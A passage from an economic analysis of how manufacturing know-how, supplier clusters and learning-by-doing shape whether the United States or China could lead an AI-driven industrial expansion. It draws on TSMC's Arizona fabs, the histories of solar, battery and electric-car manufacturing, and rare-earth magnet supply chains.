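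The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem among British scientists trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. No laboratory managed it from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had already built one. Part of the reason was secrecy, but the experts also often didn't know which details mattered, such as how short to keep a particular wire.

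Intel, the American chipmaker, has a policy called "Copy Exactly". When it builds a new plant for an existing process, it reproduces the equipment, settings and even pipework of the old one, because its engineers can't be sure which differences are harmless. This requires access to the original plant, so a rival with only the blueprints has to find out what they omit by making defective products.

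### Why suppliers cluster

An industrial cluster is a region where makers of a product and their suppliers work close together. The economist Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) why such regions last. Skilled workers move to where many employers want them, and employers stay where the workers are. A supplier with many customers nearby can afford an expensive machine that does only one job. People also learn the secrets of the trade from their neighbours.

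A cluster also shortens the time between a design and a working part. This speed helped the drone maker DJI outcompete GoPro. In Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, an engineer whose robot motor overheats can order a new circuit board from a local workshop, buy components in the Huaqiangbei electronics market, have a nearby machine shop alter the casing, and test the result a few days later. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* says that Shenzhen and neighbouring Dongguan are now building robotics clusters, with research institutes, parts makers and test facilities close together.

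AI could make this advantage larger. Suppose each revision takes four days of engineering, plus a wait for parts of three days in Shenzhen or 21 days elsewhere. The Shenzhen firm finishes revisions about 3.6 times as fast. If AI cut the engineering time to almost nothing, the Shenzhen firm would be almost seven times as fast, because only the wait would be left. However, if better simulation cut the number of revisions from ten to two, the distant firm would save far more time than the Shenzhen firm.

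### How large the effects are

The best-known measurement of what firms gain from their neighbours comes from *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (2010), by the economists Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti. The paper compares the counties that the owners of 47 large American plants chose with the counties they named as runners-up. Companies choose good locations, so a comparison with places that have no large factories would partly measure the advantages of the location. Productivity at existing factories in the winning and losing counties had followed similar trends before the choice, but five years after it, productivity was about 12% higher in the winning counties. The gain was larger for factories that used similar technology to the new plant or hired the same kinds of worker, as Marshall's explanation predicts.

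*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) studied more recent deals and found no strong evidence that subsidised plants raised growth in the wider area, so the 12% estimate may be too high in general. Even if it is right, 12% is small in an industrial explosion, because an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in two months. But the estimate is for adding one plant, and a country without a cluster lacks hundreds of them, so its total disadvantage could be larger.

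César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann tried to measure the know-how of whole countries in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They couldn't observe know-how directly, so they inferred it from exports. A country that exports many products probably knows how to do many things, and a product that few countries export is probably hard to make. They start with a table M, in which an entry is 1 if a product makes up a larger share of a country's exports than of world trade, and 0 otherwise. Adding along a country's row gives its diversity, and adding down a product's column gives the number of countries that export it. They then refine each country's score by averaging over its products:

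k(c, N) = (1 / k(c, 0)) × Σₚ M(c, p) × k(p, N−1)

Here k(c, 0) is the diversity of country c, and k(p, N−1) is the previous score of product p. Products get new scores in the same way, from the countries that export them. After several rounds, the scores separate a country that exports many easy-to-make products from one that also exports products few other countries can make.

In *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (2011), Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues found that a measure of this kind accounted for about 75% of the variation in income per person among 75 countries that don't depend on natural resources. Countries whose exports were more complex than their income would suggest also tended to grow faster afterwards. That fits the idea that know-how causes growth, but rich countries can also afford the schools and machines that complex products need.

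*The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007), an earlier paper by the same group with Bailey Klinger and Albert-László Barabási, is more relevant to a country entering a new industry. It treats two products as close if countries that export one usually export the other. A country that already exported something very close to a product had about a 15% chance of becoming a significant exporter of that product within five years, while a country that exported nothing close had almost no chance. Countries that make cars and machine tools are therefore much better placed to make robots than countries that make neither, but even they have usually needed more than five years.

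Japan, Switzerland, South Korea and Germany usually come near the top of complexity rankings, above both the United States and China. These rankings measure the range of a country's know-how but not how much it can produce. They are better evidence that an alliance would lead an industrial explosion than that China, or the United States alone, would.

### TSMC in Arizona

The American plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, are the best recent test of how fast a company can move advanced know-how when it wants to. In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for a $12 billion plant and planned to start production there in 2024. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced a second chip factory, or fab, to open in 2026, and put the cost of the two at about $40 billion. It has since raised the planned investment to $265 billion.

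TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021, and Focus Taiwan reported that the first production equipment would arrive in December 2022. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that production would slip to 2025 because Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install such equipment. The company planned to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions objected that local workers could do the job and asked Congress to block about 500 visas. They accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign labour. That December, the two sides reached an agreement that promised more training for local workers and still let TSMC bring in foreign specialists.

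TSMC also transferred know-how by moving engineers between Taiwan and the United States. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training, many of them for a year or more, and in 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. Some American employees complained of long hours and of meetings held in Mandarin, and a group sued the company in 2024, accusing it of favouring Taiwanese staff.

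The first fab reached high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, so the delay was much shorter than Liu had feared. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan. The head of TSMC's American business had said in 2024 that early yields were about four percentage points higher than in Taiwan. Both claims come from the company, but its production for customers is a partial check on them. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026.

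Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in America vary widely because they measure different things. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that American chips cost 50% more to make. The company's finance chief said in 2023 that constructing a factory building in America cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. But the machines inside cost about the same anywhere and account for most of the expense of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. TechInsights, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said her company paid 5% to 20% more for chips from Arizona.

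The extra cost reduces TSMC's profits but doesn't threaten them. The profit of TSMC's American subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's November 2025 report. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen 2026) reported that the first fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026. On its October 2026 results call, TSMC said it expected its foreign plants to lower its gross margin, then 66.4%, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years (Chinese transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*).

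The table shows what TSMC had built in Arizona by early December 2026.

| Plant | State | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4-nanometre chips) | Making chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3-nanometre) | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab (2-nanometre and a newer process) | Under construction, with equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
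| Fourth fab | Early construction since spring 2026 | No date |
| Fifth fab | Broke ground on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First advanced-packaging plant | Early construction since spring 2026 | No date |

Packaging joins several pieces of silicon, often including fast memory, into one finished processor. AI chips need TSMC's most advanced packaging, which Arizona can't yet supply, so an American-made AI chip may have to cross the Pacific to be packaged. Packaging is scarce in general, and in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

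### How long the transfer took

TSMC needed about four and a half years from announcing its first American fab to making chips there in volume, and about three and a half from the start of construction. It took this long even though TSMC had the original plant, its experts, its usual equipment suppliers and a promise of American subsidies. A rival whose industry doubled every year would grow elevenfold in three and a half years.

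However, most of that time went on building the fab and installing the equipment. Once the fab was producing chips in volume, its yields soon matched Taiwan's. Arizona wasn't a hard test of transferring know-how, because TSMC had already been making 4-nanometre chips for more than two years and knew most of what could go wrong. People brought the tacit knowledge from Taiwan fairly quickly, and the slowest part was finding workers who could build and equip the plant.

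The second fab suggests that later transfers are faster. The first fab took about two years to go from the arrival of equipment to volume production. The second began installing equipment in the second half of 2026 and should reach volume production about a year later. That is close to the normal pace. Testing and ramping up a new fab's lines can take up to a year after installation, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). GeekRadar explains that engineers have to get the line to make usable chips consistently, and each customer has to test its own designs on it.

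The second fab is still behind its original date of 2026, but a lack of know-how probably isn't the main reason. TSMC first moved production back to 2028, saying the timing depended on demand and American subsidies. It brought the date forward to 2027 when its American customers asked for chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC reported in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the building was already complete and equipment would go in during 2026, so the building had stood without its machines for at least half a year.

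TSMC's first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, took about a year less than the Arizona plant. Construction began in 2022, and the plant also reached volume production in late 2024. Some of the difference is because it makes older and simpler chips. But Kumamoto already had a Sony chip plant and a factory owned by Tokyo Electron, which makes chip equipment, so the local builders and technicians had done similar work before.

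Arizona is gaining a supplier cluster, with dozens of supplier projects since 2020, but it remains years behind Taiwan's newest technology. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will do so in Arizona almost five years later. For 2-nanometre chips, the gap will probably be about four years. Taiwan's government wants the newest processes to stay in Taiwan, so even though TSMC is cooperative, it isn't free to transfer everything it knows.

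### Shortages of workers

American factories may lack the workers to expand even with the right know-how. CSIS cites a 2021 projection that American manufacturers will be short of 2.1 million workers by 2030, about a sixth of today's manufacturing workforce. The projection came from the consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, which belongs to the main lobby group for American manufacturers. In a 2024 update, they predicted that 1.9 million jobs could go unfilled between 2024 and 2033.

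Both numbers are forecasts that draw on a survey of employers, who have a reason to complain of shortages because they want cheaper training and more visas. Official statistics showed only about 400,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in 2025, and firms could fill many of them by paying more. But the shortage would be much worse if the United States tried to double its industry in a year or two while people still did the physical work.

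China's best-known estimate is far larger and less reliable. At the end of 2016, three Chinese ministries predicted a shortage of nearly 30 million workers in ten priority industries by 2025. They seem to have subtracted the number of workers in 2015 from the number they expected to need in 2025, which assumes that nobody would join these industries in ten years. In machine tools and robots, for example, they counted 4.5 million workers, forecast a need for 9 million, and reported a shortage of 4.5 million.

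China has trouble finding skilled technicians, and many young people avoid factory work. But its urban youth unemployment rate stayed above 14% throughout 2025, so it has people it could train. If AI could turn beginners into competent machinists within weeks, both countries could fill their vacancies, and China would still have many more people to draw on.

### Whether AI could replace the know-how

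Polanyi's standard example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which people can do without being able to explain how. Computers now do it well because they learn from millions of photographs instead of an explanation. An AI system might learn in the same way to judge a weld from a camera image, or to detect from the sound that a cutting tool is going blunt. AI may therefore be able to learn know-how that workers can't put into words, but it needs examples to learn from.

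Existing factories have most of those examples. A modern chip plant already records the temperature, pressure and chemistry of nearly every step, along with the defects that follow. TSMC could train AI on decades of these records and would then need fewer engineers to start up its next plant. A newcomer with better AI but no records would have to make its own mistakes first. It might learn more from each mistake, but a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced fab. A problem that required four complete runs in a row would take a year to solve, and better AI would save time mainly by needing fewer runs.

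Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras, which would produce new recordings every shift and so favour countries with many factories. If one in ten manufacturing workers wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, China would collect about 21 billion hours of recordings and the United States 2.6 billion. Much of this would be repetitive, and recordings from a few excellent gear factories in Japan or Germany might be worth more than millions of hours of footage of people packing boxes.

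The best evidence that AI can pass on tacit knowledge comes from a call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained most, and the most skilled agents gained little. After two months with the assistant, beginners did as well as agents with more than six months' experience but no assistant. The assistant had learned from recorded conversations which replies worked best, so it passed the better agents' habits on to the others.

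A call centre is close to ideal for this because the job consists entirely of words that the company already stores. Factory trials are scarce, and most measure workers' opinions of a system rather than their output. In one of the more careful studies, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2024) gave factory staff a chatbot that answered questions from manuals and experienced operators' notes. The staff thought it would help them find information and fix problems faster, but they still preferred to learn from a human expert when one was available.

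Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate depends on continuous AI direction of manual workers, which no published trial seems to have tested. An older experiment with human advisers gives some idea of what good direction can do. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues paid consultants to spend months improving how randomly chosen textile plants in India were run. The consultants taught basic methods such as recording defects, servicing machines on schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that had received only a short assessment.

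That 17% gain is far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms. AI could supervise every machine at all hours, which no consultant can, so its gain may be much larger than 17%. But the owners of the Indian plants had left simple improvements undone for years, and the plants had dropped about half of the new practices several years after the consultants left. Workers and managers might also ignore an AI adviser.

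American AI companies could get the records they lack by directing factories in allied countries such as Germany and Japan. Their owners would be giving away what makes the factories hard to replace, so they would probably demand a high price or insist that the records stay in the country. China is unlikely to let American AI into its factories.

Established manufacturers would be most vulnerable once robots had learned the work. A person needs years to become a good machinist and can teach only a few others, but a company can copy a trained robot's software to a million identical robots in a day. The first country to record its know-how as robot software could build factories wherever it had the machines and materials. However, a spy could then steal decades of experience by copying the files.

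## Incumbents and late entrants in solar, batteries and electric vehicles

Chinese companies made less than 2% of the world's solar cells in 2003 and more than 60% in 2011. The established makers in Japan, Germany and the United States had many more years of experience but still fell behind. If something similar happened in an industrial explosion, the first country to have robots building robots might lose its lead to one that started later.

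### Advantages of starting first and of starting late

An incumbent, or established producer, often has lower costs because it has had more practice. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output (the total made so far) doubles. If the drop is 20%, a company that has made eight times as many robots as its rival can build each one for about half as much. It can then use its profits to develop the next model and data from its customers to improve that model.

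Late entrants have advantages too. The economic historian Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that industrialisation often went faster in backward countries than it had in advanced ones, and took a different form. Germany didn't have to invent the steam engine, and it could build large modern steelworks while Britain was still using older, smaller ones. Big banks in Germany and the state in Russia supplied the money where private savings were too small to pay for such plants.

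Borrowing technology explains how a country catches up, but not why it would overtake the leader. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains overtaking with a model in which experience raises productivity but stays within a country. The leader keeps its advantage as long as the technology stays the same, but when a new technology appears, the old experience is no help.

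Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old technology. The new one yields only 70 at first, but 150 after enough practice. Firms in the leading country have no reason to switch. But if wages in the following country are half as high, 70 units a day is profitable there. Its firms adopt the new technology, gain practice and overtake the leading country's. Brezis and her co-authors give the example of the Dutch, who were rich from shipping and banking in the eighteenth century and left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

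The model assumes that firms can't keep what they learn to themselves. A company that could, or a government, might accept a few years of losses to master the new technology first. Low wages would also stop being an advantage once robots did the work. In an industrial explosion, this kind of leapfrogging would probably require the leader to misjudge the new technology or be too committed to the old one.

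### How much chipmakers learned from one another

The best measurement of how much experience protects an incumbent comes from memory chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used the quarterly shipments of individual firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. They defined a firm's experience, E, as

E = Qᵢ + α(Q_c − Qᵢ) + γ(Q_w − Q_c)

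Here Qᵢ is the firm's own cumulative output, Q_c is its country's and Q_w is the world's. α measures how much the firm learns from a chip made by another firm in its country, compared with one of its own, and γ measures the same for a chip made abroad. If both were 0, a firm would learn only from its own chips, and if both were 1, it would learn as much from any other firm's chips as from its own.

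The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned about three times as much from its own chips as from another firm's. Whether the other firm was in the same country made no clear difference. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled.

These numbers imply a limit on a newcomer's disadvantage. Suppose one incumbent has made 100 million chips and a newcomer has made none. If the newcomer learns 30% as much from the incumbent's chips as from its own, it starts with experience equivalent to making 30 million. Its costs would be about 47% higher than the incumbent's, a gap that cheap labour or a subsidy might cover.

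Experience also carried over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found substantial carryover in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven new firms entered successfully and five left. An incumbent's advantage in making robots might be equally short-lived if AI kept redesigning the robots.

The estimates are not very robust. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall steadily with time as well as with experience, the learning rate for one generation dropped from 18% to 1%. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge passed between firms. If it passed through engineers who changed jobs or suppliers who served several customers, a secretive leader could probably keep much more of it to itself.

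### Solar panels

The lead in solar cells passed from the United States to Japan and then to China. Most of the figures in the table come from *The Compressed Development of China's Photovoltaic Industry* (Marukawa 2012). The last figure, from a solar research programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA-PVPS 2025), is for finished panels instead of cells.

| Year | Country | Share of world production |
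|---|---|---|
| 1981 | United States | 75% |
| 1987 | Japan | 45% |
| 2004 | Japan | 55% |
| 2011 | China | 62% |
| 2024 | China | 86% |

At first, changes in demand shifted the lead in solar manufacturing. The American space programme and military bought more than half of the world's solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nemet's *Solar Photovoltaics* (2012). The US government cut its support in the 1980s, while Japanese companies sold small cells for calculators and watches. In 1994 Japan began subsidising rooftop panels.

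Japan ended that subsidy in 2005. By then Germany was the largest market, because German law guaranteed solar panel owners a high price for their electricity, almost three times the retail price in 2006. The German company Q-Cells started making cells in 2001 and passed Japan's Sharp as the largest maker in 2007.

Chinese solar companies could sell to Germany, so they didn't need demand at home. They exported more than 95% of their output in the late 2000s, according to *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010). The paper's interviews with ten of these companies suggest that they acquired the technology mainly by buying foreign machines and hiring Chinese executives who had studied or worked abroad. Foreign investment in factories came later, and licences played almost no part.

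Some equipment makers sold complete production lines, which a company could run without much experience. Suntech, which became the world's largest solar manufacturer in 2010, started more cheaply. According to *Revisiting the history books*, Suntech reported spending $2.5 million in 2002 and 2003, mostly on equipment for its first 25 megawatts of capacity. Much of that equipment was second-hand. Germany's SolarWorld spent €40 million on a complete 30-megawatt line at about the same time.

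Chinese companies entered fastest at the stages of solar manufacturing where the most suppliers sold complete production lines. De la Tour and colleagues counted 26 such suppliers for panels, 15 for cells, nine for wafers (the thin slices of silicon that become cells) and one for the silicon blocks from which wafers are cut. In 2007, China had 27% of the world market in cells and panels, but less than 5% in blocks and wafers and 2.5% in purified silicon. It eventually caught up in blocks, wafers and purified silicon too, and in 2022 the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* projected that its share of all three would soon reach almost 95%.

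Researchers disagree about how much of this success came from subsidies. Marukawa emphasises that most of the companies were private and raised money on American stock exchanges. Nahm (2023), in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*, gives more credit to provincial and city governments. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) that subsidies were essential. Local state-owned banks lent Suntech $3.7 billion between 2005 and 2012, and state banks later offered the industry more than $40 billion in credit.

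An American research team calculated that Chinese panels were about 20% cheaper than American ones in 2012, and that subsidies explained only a sixth of the difference. Larger factories and nearby suppliers explained the rest. ITIF objects that China couldn't have built those factories without state-directed lending. This objection is convincing for the years after 2009. In 2011, the median operating margin of a group of large, mostly Chinese makers was about minus 40%, and private investors would be unlikely to have funded such losses for long. But China was already the largest producer by 2009, and the central government had given little direct help until then.

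In solar, Chinese companies won with the old technology, the opposite of what happens in the leapfrogging model. The price of purified silicon rose from $66 a kilogram in 2005 to $450 in April 2008, and Sharp responded by building a huge plant for cells that needed very little silicon. A year later, the price was back to $65. Many American start-ups had made a similar bet on thin-film cells. ITIF cites a study that found 27 of 34 such start-ups left the industry.

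Production experience may also have mattered less in solar than in chips. Nemet finds that larger factories, more efficient cells and cheaper silicon account for almost all of the fall in panel costs up to the mid-2000s, and that experience contributed rather little. If so, a newcomer with enough money could buy most of what made the incumbents' panels cheap.

### Batteries and electric cars

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Japanese companies still made around nine-tenths of the world's supply at the end of the decade. South Korea's LG and Samsung started production in about 1999 and passed the Japanese makers in 2011. They could buy Japanese machines and materials, and their own phone and laptop divisions were customers for the batteries.

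China's rise took about as long as South Korea's, or longer if counted from the first Chinese makers. BYD began making batteries in 1995, using low-wage workers for jobs that Japanese factories had automated. CATL, which was spun out of a Japanese-owned battery company in 2011, became the largest battery supplier to electric carmakers in 2017. It benefited from a government rule that, from 2015 until 2019, effectively reserved China's electric car subsidies for cars with batteries from an approved list of makers, which left out LG and Samsung.

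A change of technology also helped, much as Brezis and colleagues describe. South Korean makers concentrated on nickel-based batteries, which store more energy. Chinese makers also developed iron-based ones, which an American laboratory had invented in the 1990s. These were cheaper but gave cars a shorter range. As they improved, carmakers in other countries began to use them, and the South Koreans had to catch up. China now has about 80% of the world's capacity across the lithium-ion supply chain and 97% for anode materials, according to pv magazine Australia's *China clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

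China had been trying to catch up in cars since the 1980s by requiring foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese companies. The results were disappointing, and in 2020 Chinese brands still had less than 40% of their home market. Electric cars made much of the foreign carmakers' experience with engines and gearboxes irrelevant. By 2024, Chinese brands' share had risen to about 65%, and China was making around 70% of the world's electric cars.

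The pioneers of electric cars were also foreign. Nissan launched its Leaf in 2010, and Tesla was the largest maker for several years until BYD passed it in 2025. China's government had subsidised buyers since about 2010, and some large cities made it much easier to register an electric car than a petrol one. Foreign investment mattered more than in solar, because Tesla's Shanghai factory, which opened in 2019, gave Chinese suppliers a demanding customer. These causes are hard to separate, but the subsidies came years before China had a strong electric car industry, and joint ventures with foreign carmakers had failed to produce a strong petrol car industry.

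### Northvolt, advanced chips and jet engines

Newcomers can also fail even with plenty of money and orders. Northvolt, a Swedish company that two former Tesla executives started in 2016, was Europe's most ambitious attempt to build its own battery industry. It raised about $15 billion and had orders from Volkswagen and BMW. In 2023, its first factory made about 80 megawatt-hours of batteries, half a percent of its planned annual output of 16 gigawatt-hours. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025.

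Northvolt had too few people who had run a battery factory, and it was also trying to make its own materials, recycle batteries and plan factories in several countries. Access to equipment was a smaller problem, because it had bought machines from Chinese and South Korean suppliers. LG's plant in Poland also made many defective cells in its early years, but LG could send experienced engineers and cover the losses with income from elsewhere.

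China has made slow progress in advanced chips despite decades of state support. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, started in 2000 and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. Export controls have kept SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced machines, while TSMC has continued to improve its chips.

Jet engines have taken even longer. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, but was still putting Russian engines into new fighters in the late 2010s. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company. Nobody sells a complete production line for modern jet engines. The hottest blades work in gas above their melting point, so manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal and cool it through tiny holes. Regulators also require years of tests, and a company makes thousands of engines instead of millions, so it has fewer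 chances to learn.

### American and European attempts to return

The United States has used tariffs and tax credits to rebuild some panel assembly. It made 23 gigawatts of panels in 2024, about 3% of the world total, according to IEA-PVPS. Earlier manufacturing steps, such as making wafers, are much harder to bring back. pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025) reports that China made 97% of the world's wafers in 2024.

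Demand is also less certain than it was for Chinese companies in the 2000s. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency cut its forecast for new American solar capacity by almost 40% after the government began to phase out tax credits and restrict projects on federal land. A company won't build a wafer plant that needs ten years of sales if the next government's policies may end demand for its wafers.

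The Swiss company Meyer Burger sold solar equipment to Chinese manufacturers for years. In 2020 it decided to use its best machines itself and make panels in Germany. It couldn't match Chinese prices, closed its German panel factory in 2024 and became insolvent in 2025.

Battery manufacturing has returned most successfully through foreign companies. South Korean and Japanese makers own most of the large battery plants in the United States, either alone or jointly with American carmakers. Ford has licensed CATL's technology for a plant in Michigan. Working with an incumbent is probably faster than starting a new company like Northvolt, but it requires the incumbent's consent.

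### Why some newcomers succeeded

| Newcomer | Could it buy the machines? | Would customers accept a somewhat worse product? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China in solar cells | Yes | Yes, if it was cheaper | World leader within about eight years |
| China in batteries | Yes | Yes, in cheaper cars | Leader after about 20 years |
| Northvolt | Yes | Rarely | Bankrupt after nine years |
| China in advanced chips | Only some | Mostly at home | Still behind after more than 20 years |
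| China in jet engines | Mostly no | Only its own armed forces | Still behind after more than 30 years |

Newcomers did best where they could buy the manufacturing equipment and earn money while they learned. Marukawa estimates that a solar cell one percentage point less efficient could still compete if it cost 8% less. An airline can't accept an engine that sometimes fails in exchange for a lower price, and carmakers are nearly as strict about batteries that might catch fire.

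China also had many more companies trying. More than 500 worked in its solar supply chain in 2013, and the central government was trying to get rid of most of them. Suntech went bankrupt that year, but other companies used what its engineers had learned, and China kept its lead. When Northvolt failed, Europe had few other battery makers of its own that could take its place.

When China entered each of these industries, it already had electronics factories, chemical plants and a great many engineers. Its successes are therefore stronger evidence that a large industrial base helps a country enter new industries than that starting late is an advantage in itself.

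### If output doubled every year

Solar manufacturing has already grown almost as fast as industry would in an industrial explosion. World solar cell production rose 32-fold between 2003 and 2010, doubling about every 17 months. Grist's *Solar PV breaks records in 2010* (2011) reports that China's output had at least doubled every year for seven years.

In an industry that doubles every year or two, the lead goes to whoever adds factories fastest, so incumbents can lose it even while growing quickly. European solar cell production rose by 49% in 2010 and Japanese production by 45%, but Greentech Media's *PV News Annual Data Collection Results* shows that their combined share of the world's cells fell from 54% in 2007 to 22% in 2010.

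Chinese solar companies could grow faster than the solar industry as a whole because they drew on the rest of the world economy. They used German machines, American investors' money and European customers, and the industry was too small to strain the supply of steel or machine tools. If every industry were trying to double at once, a newcomer would have to compete with all of them for equipment. A country that made its own equipment would be in a much better position.

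The same delay would also leave a newcomer much further behind. A 2026 model on ChatGDP, a blog whose author makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, assumes that poorer countries get the same boost to growth from advanced AI as leading ones, but several years later. With a ten-year lag and growth that reaches 18% a year, they end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the lag. If output doubled every year, a ten-year lag would leave a country with about a thousandth of the leader's output, other things being equal.

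The lag might shrink as growth sped up, though. In the ChatGDP model, firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so the lag D is

D = h × log₂(c)

Here h is the time machine costs take to halve, and c is how many times more expensive machines are, relative to labour, in the country that is behind. If c is 10, the lag is about ten years when machine costs halve every three years, and a little over three years when they halve every year.

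The lag leaves an output gap of c^(h/T), where T is the time output takes to double. If machine costs halved as fast as output doubled, the gap would be tenfold whether a doubling took three years or three months. Faster growth would therefore help the leader only if machine costs didn't fall correspondingly faster.

ChatGDP counts China as a leading economy, so the ten-year lag isn't a forecast for China. An American factory worker costs about 3.3 times as much as a Chinese one, but a robot arm costs only about 2.2 times as much to build in America. If machine costs halved every three years, the formula implies that each task would become worth automating nearly two years sooner in the United States than in China. But Chinese factories already install about nine times as many robots as American ones, so state support and the size of China's industry seem to matter more than this difference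 in wages.

### If incumbents stopped selling their machines

German equipment makers helped destroy their country's solar industry by selling machines to China. "The equipment manufacturers are to blame," one German chief executive told a researcher, according to ITIF. The equipment makers had good reasons to sell, since China was a growing market and their competitors would have sold there instead. Chinese companies later learned to make the machines too, and undercut the Germans.

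An embargo is easier when few companies sell the equipment. Fifteen companies could sell complete production lines for solar cells, but only one could sell a line for silicon blocks. China took far longer to master the steps for which it could buy less equipment. That delay made little difference in the end, but a similar one could decide who led an industrial explosion.

Companies would also have a stronger reason to keep the machines they make. If a robot paid for itself in five months, its maker might earn more by using it than by selling it at today's prices. Buyers could offer more, but a government worried about its rivals might still forbid the sale. Tobin notes that China's rise depended on foreign technology, expertise and capital, and that democracies are now restricting all three. Since 2025, China has also restricted exports of some of its battery-making technology.

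### How much AI could shorten copying

Solar manufacturing was quick to copy even without AI. Suntech started its first production line about a year after it was founded, but China then needed most of a decade to build enough factories to lead the world. AI that copied designs instantly would have saved perhaps a year, unless it also sped up construction.

AI could help more where know-how is the main obstacle. ChatGDP grants that an AI system might replace the chemical engineers a Nigerian plant lacks and sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh expensive capital and unreliable electricity. Those obstacles are much smaller in China or the United States. An AI adviser might have solved some of Northvolt's problems with defective cells, although it would have needed data from working factories. It would save less time on a jet engine that has to run for thousands of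 hours in tests.

If copying took only a year, higher costs wouldn't keep a newcomer out. Suppose an incumbent's cumulative output doubles every year and a newcomer follows the same path a year later. With the spillovers and learning rate that Irwin and Klenow estimated, the newcomer's costs would be only about 12% higher. But the newcomer would have only half as many machines.

The United States would be the late entrant in batteries, solar panels and most robot parts, and China in advanced chips and the best AI. Each would try to copy the other. American companies could save years by buying Chinese production equipment, as Chinese companies once bought German equipment, but only while China allowed the sales.

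## Minerals and magnets against advanced chips

Most robot motors need strong, light magnets, and China makes about 94% of the world's supply. The United States and its allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. Either side could slow the other's hardware loop by refusing to sell. China's export controls have stopped foreign car factories within weeks, but China will probably take longer to replace the chips than its rivals will take to replace the magnets.

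### From ore to robot motor

The strongest magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Magnet makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, so that the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor. Getting from ore to motor takes five steps:

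1. Miners crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths.
2. Refiners dissolve the concentrate and separate it into oxides of each element. The elements are so alike chemically that the liquid typically passes through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates them a little further.
3. Metal producers turn the oxides into metal, usually by running an electric current through molten salt.
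4. Magnet makers melt the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heat it until it forms a solid block.
5. Motor makers fix the magnets to a rotor, which turns when current flows through the copper coils around it.

| Step | China's share of world output | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining | 85% | 2025 |
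| Metal production | about 90% | 2020 |
| Magnets | 94% | 2024 |

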